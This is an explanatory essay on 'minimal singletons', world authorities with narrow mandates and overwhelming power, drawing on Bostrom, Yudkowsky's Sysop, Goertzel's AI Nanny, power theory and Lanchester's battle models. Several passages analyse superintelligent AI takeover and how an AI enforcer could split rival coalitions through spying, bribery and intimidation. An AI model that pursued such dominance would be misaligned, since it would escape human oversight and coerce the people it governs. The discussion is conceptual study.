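# Narrow mandate and overwhelming power in a minimal singleton

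## What a minimal singleton is

A minimal singleton is a single highest authority over the world that enforces only a few rules and leaves everything else to others. It might forbid one class of weapon and otherwise take no part in how people govern themselves, trade or live. It could be a body of people, a machine or a mixture of both. The idea comes largely from writers on the long-term future and on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), who expected technologies that rival states could not control.

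### Bostrom's definition

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. He took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member. The agency must be able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were within reach. Many singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

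Bostrom left open who or what the agency is. A democratic world republic could qualify, and so could a world dictatorship, or a friendly machine so powerful that nobody could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. A universal moral code with no ruler behind it could also qualify, if it is prescriptive enough to coordinate the behaviour of a whole world society. Such a code might spread by telling its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people accept it, and can monitor and enforce compliance well enough, those still outside find it in their own interest to join, and the code may become universal. In Bostrom's account, all these arrangements can solve coordination problems on a global scale.

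None of this determines how much the agency does from day to day. Bostrom observed that a singleton could contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and that a superintelligent machine might make itself almost undetectable to the people living under it. It could act as a "subtle enforcer" of certain background conditions, guaranteeing security or carrying out some other minimal task of government. He also warned against assuming that every singleton would behave like a large human bureaucracy, which is rigid and tends to expand its own powers. He later added in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a singleton could strictly limit its own exercise of power.

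A minimal singleton is, oddly, limited in how it uses its power but not in how much power it has. Read strictly, Bostrom's definition gives even a minimal singleton effective control over taxes and borders, though it leaves those matters alone. Here, "the enforcer" means the body that carries out the singleton's task, and its "mandate" is the set of purposes for which it may act. A narrow mandate is little evidence of how strong the enforcer is, because what an enforcer does, what it could do and whom it can reach may all differ widely.

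### Superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

Two more terms explain how someone could come to hold such a position. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology or other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short EA Forum reference entry, notes that this advantage is relative to the opposition, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination can also require much more than the ability to destroy, because an arsenal that could ruin every rival does not make its owner dominant if the rivals can still strike back, now or later.

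An agency with a decisive strategic advantage could form a singleton, but it need not do so. Bostrom's example, which Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* retells for general readers, is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. A plan for international control collapsed after Stalin recognised that the Western majority on the UN Security Council could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies, and the Cold War followed. Bostrom doubts that an artificial system would hold back as a human government did. He argues that a machine would lack many of the factors that make people hesitate to stake all they own on an even chance of doubling it.

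Bostrom also thought that a singleton could arise without a technological lead, if support for one built gradually, or quickly after a catastrophe. He noted that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. He saw a long trend towards larger units of organisation, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international bodies, and judged it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. The trend is suggestive at best, because every step in it left several competing units at the top rather than one. Bostrom called the question open, and named widespread cryptography as a technology that could make some kinds of singleton harder to establish.

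### The Sysop scenario

The earliest detailed proposal for a machine of this kind predates Bostrom's paper. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length design study for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, described how one might build a "Friendly" AI, meaning one that benefits humans and does not harm them however intelligent it becomes. One possible result he listed was the Sysop (short for system operator), a superintelligent AI that serves as an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. He summed it up as "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself".

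The Sysop would do whatever the inhabitants asked, including making them superintelligent, unless the request broke one of a short set of citizenship rules. Nobody could use it to kill another person, take more than their share of the Solar System's resources, or upload someone's mind into a computer against their will. Otherwise it would not interfere. Yudkowsky imagined a person who dislikes interference and can do anything with the matter he controls, until he tries to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house and gets the equivalent of a computer's "illegal operation" message. Yudkowsky thought the details of this picture were childishly human, but he kept the moral that "omnipotence does not imply meddlesomeness". Even an Earth set aside for people who wanted no advanced technology would have the Sysop in the background. He hoped it would be unobtrusive there, but it would stop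 anyone from creating an AI on a home computer to torment.

Yudkowsky's reasons for wanting a single overlord began with Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most humans live as software in many independent communities called polises. The polises are at peace because everyone is free, immortal and rich, but Yudkowsky thought this didn't explain the peace. He argued that if attack is easier than defence at the limit of technology, a single aggressor is enough to start a war. If defence is easier, the aggressor fails, but a ruling class could torture trillions of sentient beings behind unbreakable defences. In both cases, someone has to be able to intervene before the war or torture begins.

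He added an argument about repetition, which he compared to flipping through a deck of cards until the ace of spades turns up. Suppose that many groups each build a superintelligence, and that every machine has the same small chance *p* of being an aggressor, independently of the rest. The chance that the first *n* are all peaceful is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. If *p* is one per cent, the chance that three hundred such machines are all peaceful is about five per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, and the argument assumes that the peaceful machines do not band together to police newcomers. If they did so reliably, and nobody could resist them, they would themselves be a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense.

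Brian Atkins (2001) put the case more bluntly in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, an email to a discussion list. He did not look forward to protecting himself forever from everyone who could not be trusted with AI and nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the molecular scale), and he asked what stable state there could be apart from a Sysop or total death. He allowed that there might be others and invited his correspondent to name some.

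Yudkowsky left the choice of a Sysop to the Friendly AI rather than its programmers. The AI would choose it only if it predicted good results, and would drop the idea if someone showed that neither the torture problem nor the deck-of-cards problem was real. He also treated the objection that no single entity can be trusted with power as a factual claim which, if true, would count in favour of many independent civilizations. He thought that humans abuse power because evolution gave them the tendency, and that a designed mind need not have it. In *Re: making microsingularities*, a mailing-list post from the same period, he wrote that the Sysop becomes one of the possible outcomes if that human failing does not carry over.

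Yudkowsky later changed his position. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blog post by someone who recalls hearing him present the Sysop around 2001, reports that he now urges a global ban on superintelligence. Such a ban also has a narrow mandate, and would need someone able to enforce it everywhere.

### The AI Nanny

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, proposed a temporary system with more modest intelligence. Goertzel thought that nobody knew how to build Yudkowsky's Friendly AI and that the world might not be able to wait for it. His Nanny would keep dangerous technology in check while humanity worked out how to approach the Singularity, the point at which technology produces greater-than-human intelligence. He sketched a general class of systems with roughly the following specification.

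| Part of the design | What Goertzel specified |
|---|---|
| Powers | General intelligence somewhat above the human level; links to worldwide surveillance, online and physical; control of a massive force of robots; connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of homes and buildings |
| Tasks | Prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals; help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity of common resources; stay open to thoughtful suggestions that it has misread its goals; hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years |
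| Inhibitions | Strong reluctance to modify its preprogrammed goals, to change its own intelligence rapidly, or to do anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance |

Goertzel based his case for a Nanny on five premises. The first is that people cannot practicably halt the advance of technology. The second is that as technology advances, smaller groups can do greater damage with less intelligence and money, and the third is that humans become less and less able to monitor what is going on. The fourth is that a Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that could reliably bring about a good Singularity. The fifth is a value judgement that a permanent or very long restraint on new technology would be undesirable, which explains the handover date. He admitted that the figure of 200 years was somewhat arbitrary. People could launch the Nanny again if the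 hard problems were still unsolved by then, but if someone solved them after 20 years, everyone would have to wait another 180. He replied only "Oops" to the worry that a fatal flaw might be discovered just after the machine was switched on, too late to undo the mistake.

The academic version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), allows for a Nanny that holds off the Singularity forever as well as one that delays it. A builder could therefore leave out the handover.

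The machine would also be more powerful than the name "Nanny" suggests. Goertzel suggested that it might stand as far above humans as humans stand above apes, and Yudkowsky had used almost the same comparison, with chimpanzees, to distinguish *strong* superintelligence from the weak kind. Goertzel relied on a limit on the machine's intelligence for protection, but Yudkowsky had ruled out safeguards of that type because they might work well in the short term and would fail utterly in the long term. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised a related objection, summarised in GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Nanny AI*, that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in making a Friendly AI. If they are right, Goertzel's fourth premise fails, and so does the main reason for building the Nanny first.

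Neither proposal strictly fits the definition of a minimal singleton, which would enforce prohibitions and do nothing else. The Sysop has few prohibitions, but Yudkowsky also expected it to divide the Solar System into equal shares and perhaps to require a minimum endowment of resources before anyone could create a new citizen. It would therefore allocate property and perhaps limit population. The Nanny's mandate is wider still, because it includes ending disease and scarcity. Even its narrower task of suppressing threatening technologies has no clear limit, since a great many inventions could threaten a machine with so many responsibilities.

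### Why anyone would want one

The general case for a singleton is that some dangers arise because no authority stands above the parties involved. Two states in an arms race may both prefer that neither build a new weapon, yet both build it because neither can be sure the other will refrain. An authority able to detect and stop both would remove the reason to race. Bostrom listed arms races first among the problems that may be unsolvable without a singleton, and noted that they are costly even when no war follows. He cited a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which competing colonists burn up the resources of space in a rush to claim them. He also considered a state or small elite that gains a decisive technological lead and uses it against everyone else, and evolutionary pressures that could push a population towards a future nobody wants. These problems call for different amounts of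 government. A few well-enforced prohibitions might stop an arms race or a colonisation race, whereas Bostrom's remedy for bad evolutionary pressures, deliberately reshaping which traits succeed in a population, would interfere heavily in ordinary life. The case for a *minimal* singleton is therefore strongest where most of the damage comes from one act that it can forbid.

Even a minimal singleton needs overwhelming power to enforce its narrow mandate. If a determined state could defy it, the arms race would continue. If a group of states could overthrow it, control of it would become another goal of the arms race. Bostrom warned that when a singleton goes bad, the whole civilization goes bad with it, so a narrow mandate may not be enough to make such a powerful authority safe.

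## What an enforcer does, what it can do and whom it can reach

An enforcer's scope of action is what it actually does, measured by the range of matters it deals with, how often it acts and how severe its acts are. Its capability is what it could bring about if it tried, given the resistance it would meet. Its reach covers the people, places and activities that it can both observe and act on. A complete history of the enforcer would be enough to determine its scope. Capability and reach are harder to establish because they depend on what would happen if the enforcer attempted something it may never have tried. Its mandate is separate from all three, since an enforcer may go beyond its authorised purposes or not pursue some of them.

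### Where the distinctions come from

People often talk about "power" without separating what an actor does, what it can do and whom it can reach. For a long time, the study of international politics didn't separate them either, and treated power as a possession of states, like territory or ships. In *Power and Society* (1950), Harold Lasswell and Abraham Kaplan distinguished the weight of power (how much someone influences decisions) from its scope (which matters the influence covers) and its domain (which people it covers). David Baldwin later insisted in *Power Analysis and World Politics* that anyone who discusses power must state, or at least imply, who is influencing whom and with respect to what. By that standard, calling an enforcer "all-powerful" or "limited" means little unless we say which people it can influence and on which matters.

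The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), tried to put a number on how much power one person has over another. His starting intuition was that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who turns traffic off its usual course does have power. Dahl defined the amount of A's power, *M*, as the difference between two probabilities:

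*M* = P(B does *x*, given that A does *w*) − P(B does *x*, given that A does not do *w*)

In Dahl's example, a student has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, so *M*, the difference between the two probabilities, is 0.98. If the threat had no effect, *M* would be zero.

The same formula can describe an enforcer. Let *w* be an attempt to stop a forbidden project, and *x* the end of the project. The answer then depends on how hard the other side resists. An inspectorate might close 95 of every 100 illegal laboratories whose owners let it in, and none that an army defends. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) discusses the political theorist Brian Barry's definition of power, under which an actor has more power the more opposition he can overcome. Steven Lukes (2021), in *Power*, similarly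 distinguishes "context-bound" ability, which works only in present circumstances, from "context-transcending" ability, which works across many. An enforcer that would win only while its opponents remain divided has context-bound ability, but a minimal singleton needs the context-transcending kind.

Here, "scope" means only what the enforcer does. Most of these writers use the word for everything that someone has power over, whether or not they use that power.

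### How each can vary without the others

Dahl compared his own power with that of the New Haven police. He could almost certainly get ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon, although they would rather have left for New York. The police could get about half of the students who parked near his office to obey the time limit. Dahl was more likely to get each person to comply, but the police dealt with anyone who parked there. He concluded that no single scale could validly combine the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability. If he was right, an enforcer's overall power cannot be measured on a single scale either.

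In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) found a similar split in the history of governments. *Despotic* power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routinely negotiating with other groups, and *infrastructural* power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions throughout the territory. A Chinese emperor in principle owned the whole of China and could do as he wished with anyone in it, but he had difficulty reaching people who were out of his sight. The leaders of a modern democracy cannot simply kill their enemies or seize their property, but the state can enforce its will almost anywhere in its territory within a day. It can also tax incomes at source, which no state could do before about 1850.

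Infrastructural power is close to reach. Despotic power is not quite the same as capability, because it concerns whose agreement the rulers need. A government might have an immense army and still be unable to use it without a vote. Mann crossed his two dimensions to get four ideal types of state:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European states | Bureaucratic: modern capitalist democracies |
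| **High despotic power** | Imperial: ancient Egypt, Persia and Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, approximately |

The bureaucratic type has great organisational capacity but cannot set its own goals, which is roughly what an advocate of a minimal singleton would want from an enforcer. Mann thought the two kinds of power were related in practice. A state with more infrastructure makes more binding rules, and he expected this to make despotic power over individuals and minorities more likely. He also observed that infrastructural power has grown over the long run, while despotic power has risen and fallen without a trend.

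The clearest evidence that a state's scope and strength can change independently comes from Francis Fukuyama's work on weak and failing states. *State-Building* (Fukuyama, 2004) places the functions a state takes on, from defence and law and order to industrial policy, on one axis, and its ability to carry them out on the other. New Zealand and Russia both cut back what their governments did in the late twentieth century. New Zealand deregulated and then improved its public management, so its government did its remaining tasks better. The Russian state of the 1990s became weaker, losing the ability to collect income tax, control mafias or keep order on the streets of Moscow.

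A state can also be strong at some tasks and weak at others. Fukuyama remarked that many governments are good at jailing journalists but cannot issue visas or register businesses. An enforcer's capability may vary in the same way, so it is better described task by task than as a single level.

Reach sets an outer limit on capability, because an enforcer can do nothing to people it cannot affect even indirectly. Within that limit, the two can change independently. An enforcer could raise its capability without extending its reach by bringing heavier weapons to places it already watches. If it instead posted lightly armed inspectors in new countries, its reach would grow, but it could do little more against serious resistance than before. If nobody broke the rules in the meantime, its enforcement record would be the same in both cases.

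### Power as an ability

Lukes describes power as a potentiality "that may never be actualized". Following the philosopher Anthony Kenny, he warns against two mistakes. One is to reduce a power to its exercise, as David Hume did when he called the distinction between the two wholly frivolous. The other is to reduce a power to its vehicle, meaning whatever the power works through, as René Descartes did when he tried to identify the powers of bodies with their geometry. Political theorists call these the exercise fallacy and the vehicle fallacy, and much of their discussion draws on Peter Morriss's analysis of power.

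The exercise fallacy is treating power as a series of observable events. Lukes accuses Dahl and other political scientists of it because they judged who had power by who won actual decisions. The charge fits their method better than it fits Dahl's formula, which compares what would happen with and without an action. The problem arises when someone estimates the formula's values by counting past attempts, because an enforcer that has never acted has none to count.

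A long peace is weak evidence of a minimal singleton's power. If nobody builds a forbidden weapon for fifty years, the enforcer may be fully able to stop one, or its equipment may have rusted. Perhaps nobody wanted the weapon. Barry called the probability of getting what one wants without trying "luck". As Lukes and Haglund report, the political scientist Keith Dowding argued that a lucky group without power can't respond when someone challenges it. Dowding tests for power by changing only other people's preferences and asking whether the actor would still get its way by acting. For the enforcer, the test is whether it could still stop the weapon if a strong state decided tomorrow to build it.

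Dowding used the idea to argue that capitalists are often lucky rather than powerful, since politicians serve their interests without any pressure from them. Lukes and Haglund object to this use of it, because politicians serve those interests knowing that the economy, and therefore their chance of re-election, depends on what capitalists do. What looks like luck is then partly power. A peaceful world raises the same puzzle, because fear of an enforcer can keep people in line even when it does nothing. But the dispute is about what caused the peace, and Dowding's test is still a good one for assessing the next challenge.

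The vehicle fallacy is the opposite mistake of measuring power by counting weapons. Lukes gives the examples of Vietnam and post-war Iraq, where the United States had military superiority and still could not get what it wanted. An enforcer might likewise own more drones than all states combined and be unable to find a hidden laboratory. Dowding answers that measuring power by resources is not a fallacy if they are compared with other people's resources. This improves on a bare count, since a hundred soldiers can rule an unarmed island but would have little effect in a large war. But the comparison has to include much more than arms, because the United States was far ahead in weapons in Vietnam even relative to its opponents.

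Lukes allows that past conduct can be evidence of power and that an inventory can be a clue to where power lies. For a minimal singleton, though, both are likely to mislead. People who judge it by its conduct will underestimate its power because it hardly ever acts, while those who judge it by its arsenal may credit it with abilities it lacks.

### Range, frequency and severity

Scope of action is the most observable of the three, but even it cannot be captured by a single quantity. Range is the number of different matters in which the enforcer intervenes. Lukes points out that people may disagree about what counts as one issue, and this is especially hard to settle for an enforcer with a single broad rule. A ban on one dangerous kind of AI is a single rule, but enforcing it might require entering chip factories, data centres, universities and private homes. Counting rules would make this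 enforcer look very narrow, so the number of activities it disturbs is a fairer measure of range.

Frequency is how often an enforcer acts. We can infer almost nothing from a small number of decisions about how much each one matters. Fukuyama contrasted the head of the US central bank, who made one important decision every six weeks, whether to change interest rates, with a public school system, which makes hundreds of thousands of decisions about teaching. Yet an incompetent central banker can cause hyperinflation across a country.

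Severity is how badly an act affects the people subjected to it. Lukes notes that most people would say a judge who can impose a death sentence has greater power than one who has a wider choice of lesser penalties. He concludes that comparisons of overall power always involve value judgements, because they depend on what matters most in people's lives. Comparisons of scope involve them too, so two people could agree about everything an enforcer did last year and disagree about whether it had been minimal.

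A proposal for an enforcer that "rarely acts" leaves out something important unless it also specifies what the enforcer does when it acts. Over a century, an enforcer that fines ten thousand people every year acts a million times, while one that destroys a single city and does nothing else acts once. Judged only by the number of interventions, the second is far more restrained. Acting less often may even make each action more severe. A body that inspects every week can correct a small breach with a warning, but one that stays away until a breach threatens the whole world may have only drastic remedies left.

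### Scope set against capability

Fukuyama's chart of states gives examples of most combinations of scope and capability. He measures strength mainly by administrative competence, so the table below compares his 2004 judgments of how well these states could do their tasks, not how strong their armies were.

| | Low capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow scope of action** | The government of Sierra Leone | The US Federal Reserve, in monetary policy; no known example at world level |
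| **Broad scope of action** | The Turkish state | The French state |

Sierra Leone's government attempted little and did it badly. Turkey's, in his view, attempted more than its administration was strong enough to do. France's had wide functions and an elite bureaucracy to run them. A minimal singleton belongs with the Federal Reserve in the top right, but the resemblance is slight, because the Federal Reserve has great influence over interest rates but no army, and the US Congress could abolish it by law.

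In Lukes's terms, that is single-issue power. He compares it to money that its owner can spend on only one thing, and compares power over many issues to cash. An enforcer able to defeat any army on Earth would have power much closer to the second kind, because it could use the same forces to stop a weapons programme, move a border or close a newspaper. No existing institution combines so much general power with so little activity, so there are historical comparisons for parts of the idea but no direct test of the whole.

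### Why an enforcer does no more

An enforcer may act narrowly because it is unable to do more, because someone or something prevents it, or because it chooses not to. The same record of narrow action could result from any of these causes, but they give very different assurance about what the enforcer will do in the future.

The Russian state of the 1990s had the authority to collect income tax but failed to because it lacked the administration. An enforcer might be unable to exceed its mandate by design, for instance if it consisted only of devices that could do nothing but shut down uranium centrifuges. Such a limit lasts only until the enforcer acquires better tools. It is also hard to reconcile with the enforcer's task, because the strength needed to overcome determined states has many other uses.

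Leaders in Mann's bureaucratic states command officials, police and tax records, but other groups in society normally hold them back, so they can do little to change the basic rules without a formidable social movement behind them. A singleton cannot be held back in this way, because an outside body strong enough to stop the enforcer on any matter it chose would threaten the enforcer's supremacy, and a true singleton can prevent all such threats. Any restraint on a minimal singleton must therefore be built into the enforcer, for example through a rule that its weapons will not operate without the agreement of several officials.

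When an enforcer could do more and nobody would stop it, only its own choice limits what it does. Yudkowsky's Sysop is an example, since only its own values keep it from meddling. Kenny observed that a rational agent who has everything it needs to exercise a power may decide not to. Lukes extends the point to states and other collective agents, provided that they can coordinate well enough to act.

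With machines, it is easy to confuse being unable to do something with choosing not to. Goertzel's AI Nanny would have the robots, factories and intelligence to change its own goals, though a programmer might say it "cannot" because it is inhibited against doing so. That inhibition is a motive its designers gave it, so it is only as reliable as their ability to build motives that last. A machine without any connection to the outside world is limited differently, because new motives alone would not let it act there.

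Several of these causes can keep a body's scope narrow at once. A body may lack the staff to censor newspapers, face a court that would forbid censorship, and have no wish to try. Each additional cause makes the narrow scope more secure, provided that they do not all fail together.

### Hard cases

An armed guard who has stood in a bank for thirty years without drawing his gun has a very narrow scope of action. His capability depends on what he could do, which is probably to stop one robber but probably not ten. His reach ends near the door. If his gun were secretly empty, robbers might still stay away, so he could influence them while having almost no capability to stop a determined one. The definitions fit this case as long as the gun itself isn't counted as the power.

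In British law a bill needs royal assent, which no monarch has refused since 1708. Whether this unused veto is a capability depends on what would follow a refusal. The monarch would have blocked a law if Parliament and the ministers accepted the refusal, but would have accomplished very little if they changed the constitution within the week. Lukes distinguishes the formal powers of officials from what they can really do, and only the second is capability by the definition used here. The monarch has wide legal authority but doubtful strength, which is almost the reverse of a minimal singleton's position. Dahl would treat a veto as part of the *base* of power, a resource that has no effect until its holder uses it or threatens to, and American presidents do both.

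A lender of last resort is a body, usually a central bank, that lends to banks in a panic when nobody else will. It may go decades between major rescues and then commit enormous sums in a few days. But the banks it rescues want the money, so its record shows how much a body can do when others cooperate and reveals little about what it could do against opposition. A minimal singleton depends on being able to compel those who resist.

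The hardest case is a body that can suppress every rival but cannot tax. Bostrom's definition requires control over taxation as well as supremacy, so whether the body is a singleton depends on what "cannot" means. If the body could tax but prefers not to, it meets the definition, since Bostrom requires only the ability. It also meets the definition if its charter forbids taxation but nothing would stop it from ignoring the charter.

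Suppose instead that it has no tax offices. It could still be a singleton, because a body that can defeat any government could order governments to collect the money, much as Mann's feudal rulers governed through magnates and towns. A network of machines that destroyed any force able to threaten it, but could neither issue demands nor respond to payment, would be different. It would have the supremacy that Bostrom required but not the control. Strictly, it would not be a singleton, because no single body would have the highest authority over the matters it could not touch, and states would go on competing over them. That limit would make it less dangerous than a minimal singleton. It would also need a source of energy and spare parts that did not depend on the people it policed.

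## How strong it must be to defeat any coalition

To enforce even one rule on everyone, a minimal singleton must be stronger than any group of actors that could form a coalition against it. The strength it needs does not depend directly on how broad its mandate is. An authority that only forbids one weapon needs far fewer staff than one that also runs every country's schools, but each would need an equally strong army to defeat the same ten states.

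### The coalition argument

The argument starts from the premise that the rule must hold against everyone. A ban on engineered plagues would be of little use if it bound only the states too weak to resist inspection. Actors who could not defeat the enforcer separately might do so together, and if any feasible coalition could defeat it, the members could break the rule as soon as they agreed to. The enforcer must therefore be strong enough to defeat the strongest feasible coalition.

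Thomas Hobbes similarly measured strength against an opponent in *Leviathan* (1651), his defence of absolute government. He observed in chapter 13 that the weakest person can kill the strongest, by secret plotting or by joining with others. In chapter 17 he declined to say how many people must band together to be safe, because the number depends on "comparison with the enemy we fear". He required less than certain victory, since he considered a group large enough once the enemy's advantage was no longer so conspicuous that it would decide the war and tempt him to start it.

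How strong the enforcer must be depends largely on which coalitions are feasible. The largest conceivable one is everybody outside the enforcer, but some states would probably stay neutral or take the enforcer's side, and others could never agree on a plan. A narrow mandate can help, because people have less reason to rebel against one rule that most of them accept. But an enforcer can't rely on this, because states may join a coalition out of fear of its power or a desire to take it, whatever they think of the rule. A permanent enforcer also needs extra strength in case alliances that seem absurd today become possible in fifty years.

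The calculation must also allow for desertion by the enforcer's own staff. If an enforcer with 1,200 soldiers faces 1,000 of equal quality, and a tenth of its soldiers change sides, it will have 1,080 against 1,120, because each deserter weakens one side and strengthens the other. A machine has no soldiers to desert, but anyone who gained control of it would gain all its strength at once.

*Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the sixth chapter of Bostrom's book, explains his wise-singleton sustainability threshold. A set of capabilities passes the threshold if a wise singleton with those capabilities could take over much of the accessible universe. "Wise" means patient and alert to existential risks, and "singleton" means internally coordinated and without opponents. The threshold appears to be low, since current human intelligence would be enough. It is low because it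 leaves out opponents, who are the enforcer's main difficulty, so it does not show that a singleton could defeat any coalition with much less power.

Bostrom came much closer to the coalition argument when he described the "superpowers" that might let an AI take control of the world, such as hacking, strategizing and technology research. According to the same guide, he counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of global civilization.

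### A worked example

In 1914, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of battle that shows how much it matters whether opponents unite. Let *E* be the number of the enforcer's units and *C* the number of the coalition's, and assume that every unit can fire at any enemy unit. If each of the enforcer's units destroys enemies at the rate *e*, and each of the coalition's at the rate *c*, then

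d*C*/d*t* = −*eE* and d*E*/d*t* = −*cC*

It follows that *eE*² − *cC*² stays constant throughout the battle, so the enforcer wins a fight to the finish if *eE*² is greater than *cC*². This is Lanchester's square law. The numbers are squared because a larger force does more shooting and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

Suppose ten powers have 100 units each, and all units, including the enforcer's, are equally good. If the ten fight together, the enforcer needs more than 1,000 units to win. If it fights them one at a time, each battle reduces the square of its strength by 100², or 10,000. Ten battles reduce it by 100,000, whose square root is about 316, so the enforcer needs slightly more than 316 units. An enforcer that began with 350 would have about 335 left after the first battle and 150 after the tenth.

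Making each unit 100 times as effective helps only as much as having ten times as many units, so the enforcer would still need about 100 of these better units to beat the united ten. In each case below, it needs slightly more units than the figure shown.

| How the ten powers fight | Enforcer's units of equal quality | Enforcer's units 100 times as effective |
|---|---|---|
| All together | 1,000 | 100 |
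| Two groups of five, one after the other | 707 | 71 |
| Five pairs, one after another | 447 | 45 |
| One at a time | 316 | 32 |

An enforcer could thus cut the strength it needs by about two-thirds if it kept its opponents apart. It might strike before they joined forces, or spy on their diplomats, bribe some governments and frighten others. An AI with superpowers of strategizing and social manipulation could be very good at this. But preventing alliances would mean interfering in ordinary diplomacy, so the enforcer would need less strength only because it had a broader scope of action. If it left diplomacy alone, it would have to be strong enough to defeat all ten opponents together.

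Lanchester also proposed a linear law, for fighting that is effectively a series of duels. The enforcer then wins if *eE* is greater than *cC*. It gains nothing by meeting its opponents separately, since it loses 100 units in each of the ten battles and needs more than 1,000 either way. Quality matters far more, because about ten units 100 times as effective would match all ten powers together. The strength needed to defeat the same coalition can therefore differ by a factor of ten, depending on how the fighting takes place.

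Both laws leave out most of what decides wars, including geography, supplies, surprise and morale. They also make no allowance for anyone surrendering, hiding or recruiting, and they treat ten allied armies as a single force, though real allies seldom fight as one. The laws fit nuclear weapons especially badly, because a coalition that lost every battle could still destroy cities.

A more intelligent enforcer does not automatically have better units either. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who criticised Bostrom for assuming that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large one in power. Davis pointed out that the much larger growth in brain size before humans appeared brought no such gain in power. An AI enforcer would still have to achieve the factor of 100 in actual weapons and organisation.

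### Madison's opposite calculation

James Madison used similar arithmetic for the opposite purpose in Federalist 46, a newspaper essay of January 1788 defending the proposed US Constitution. Opponents feared that the new federal government would raise an army and crush the states. Madison replied that no country could keep more than a hundredth of its population under arms, which would give the United States an army of 25,000 to 30,000 men. It would face a militia of nearly half a million citizens, led by officers they had chosen and directed by state governments they trusted. He doubted that such an army could conquer such a militia. By the square law, even 30,000 regulars would each have to be about 280 times as effective as a militiaman to match the militia.

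Madison counted on the states to plan their resistance together, because he expected federal encroachment to alarm all of them and not just one or two. But the same army could have been useful against a single state. Half a million militiamen spread evenly over thirteen states comes to about 38,000 per state, and 30,000 regulars could beat that many even if each was less than twice as effective as a militiaman.

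In Madison's design, the weakness of the centre is the safeguard, and a minimal singleton has to give it up. The danger of a weak centre became clear in 1860 and 1861, when eleven states left the Union and the regular army had only about 16,000 men. The federal government won, but it needed four years of war and a vast number of volunteers from the loyal states. A central authority of this kind can enforce a rule against a large coalition only if enough of the other members are willing to fight for the rule.

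### The plan for a United Nations Peace Force

Governments came closest to proposing a minimal singleton in the early 1960s, although the idea of an international force was older. In 1947, The Harvard Crimson reported that American delegates to the United Nations had tentatively suggested a force of 20 divisions (about 280,000 ground troops, at roughly 14,000 men per division), 1,250 bombers, 2,250 fighter planes, three battleships and six aircraft carriers. The Soviet delegates wanted to agree on general principles before discussing numbers, and the force never came into being. It would have been far too small to overcome the Soviet Union or the United States.

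The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn wanted to remove the opposing armies as well, and their book *World Peace through World Law* (1958) proposed amendments to the UN Charter that would abolish all national military forces in ten years. Baratta, in *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, calls it a minimalist plan of world government because it aimed to abolish war rather than address all of humanity's problems. The peoples of the world would elect the General Assembly, an executive council without a veto would replace the Security Council, and a World Peace Force would be the only body with military arms. The plan also made the Charter easier to amend so that the new government's powers could grow.

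In the 1960 edition, Clark and Sohn gave the Peace Force 200,000 to 600,000 professional soldiers and 600,000 to 1.2 million partly trained reservists. The standing force would have been smaller than the armies of the great powers at the time, so it could be supreme only if those armies ceased to exist.

The US government adopted the general idea in early 1960, when Secretary of State Christian Herter said that disarmament must go together with a world authority whose military power grew as national forces shrank. The State Department's *Freedom From War* (1961) turned this into a three-stage programme.

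| Stage | National forces | International bodies |
|---|---|---|
| I | The United States and the Soviet Union cut their forces to 2.1 million men each; other militarily significant states have no more than that; production of nuclear material for weapons stops | A disarmament organisation begins inspections; states make arrangements for a Peace Force |
| II | Forces shrink substantially again; states reduce their nuclear stocks and close or convert agreed bases | The UN establishes a permanent Peace Force |
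| III | States keep only the non-nuclear forces that they need for internal order | The Peace Force is fully operational, and no state has the military power to challenge it |

An American treaty outline circulated by the United Nations would have cut each listed category of armament by 30 per cent in a three-year first stage. *Freedom From War* did not specify the Peace Force's size, only that it would have "agreed types and quantities" of weapons.

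Its promise that no *state* could challenge the force is weaker than the coalition argument requires, because several states might challenge it together. If a hundred states each kept 50,000 armed police for internal order, none could defeat a Peace Force of 600,000 alone, but together they would have five million police. By the square law, each soldier would have to be about 70 times as effective as each police officer for the force to match them. Tanks and aircraft might give the soldiers that advantage in open battle, though probably not in a hundred countries at once.

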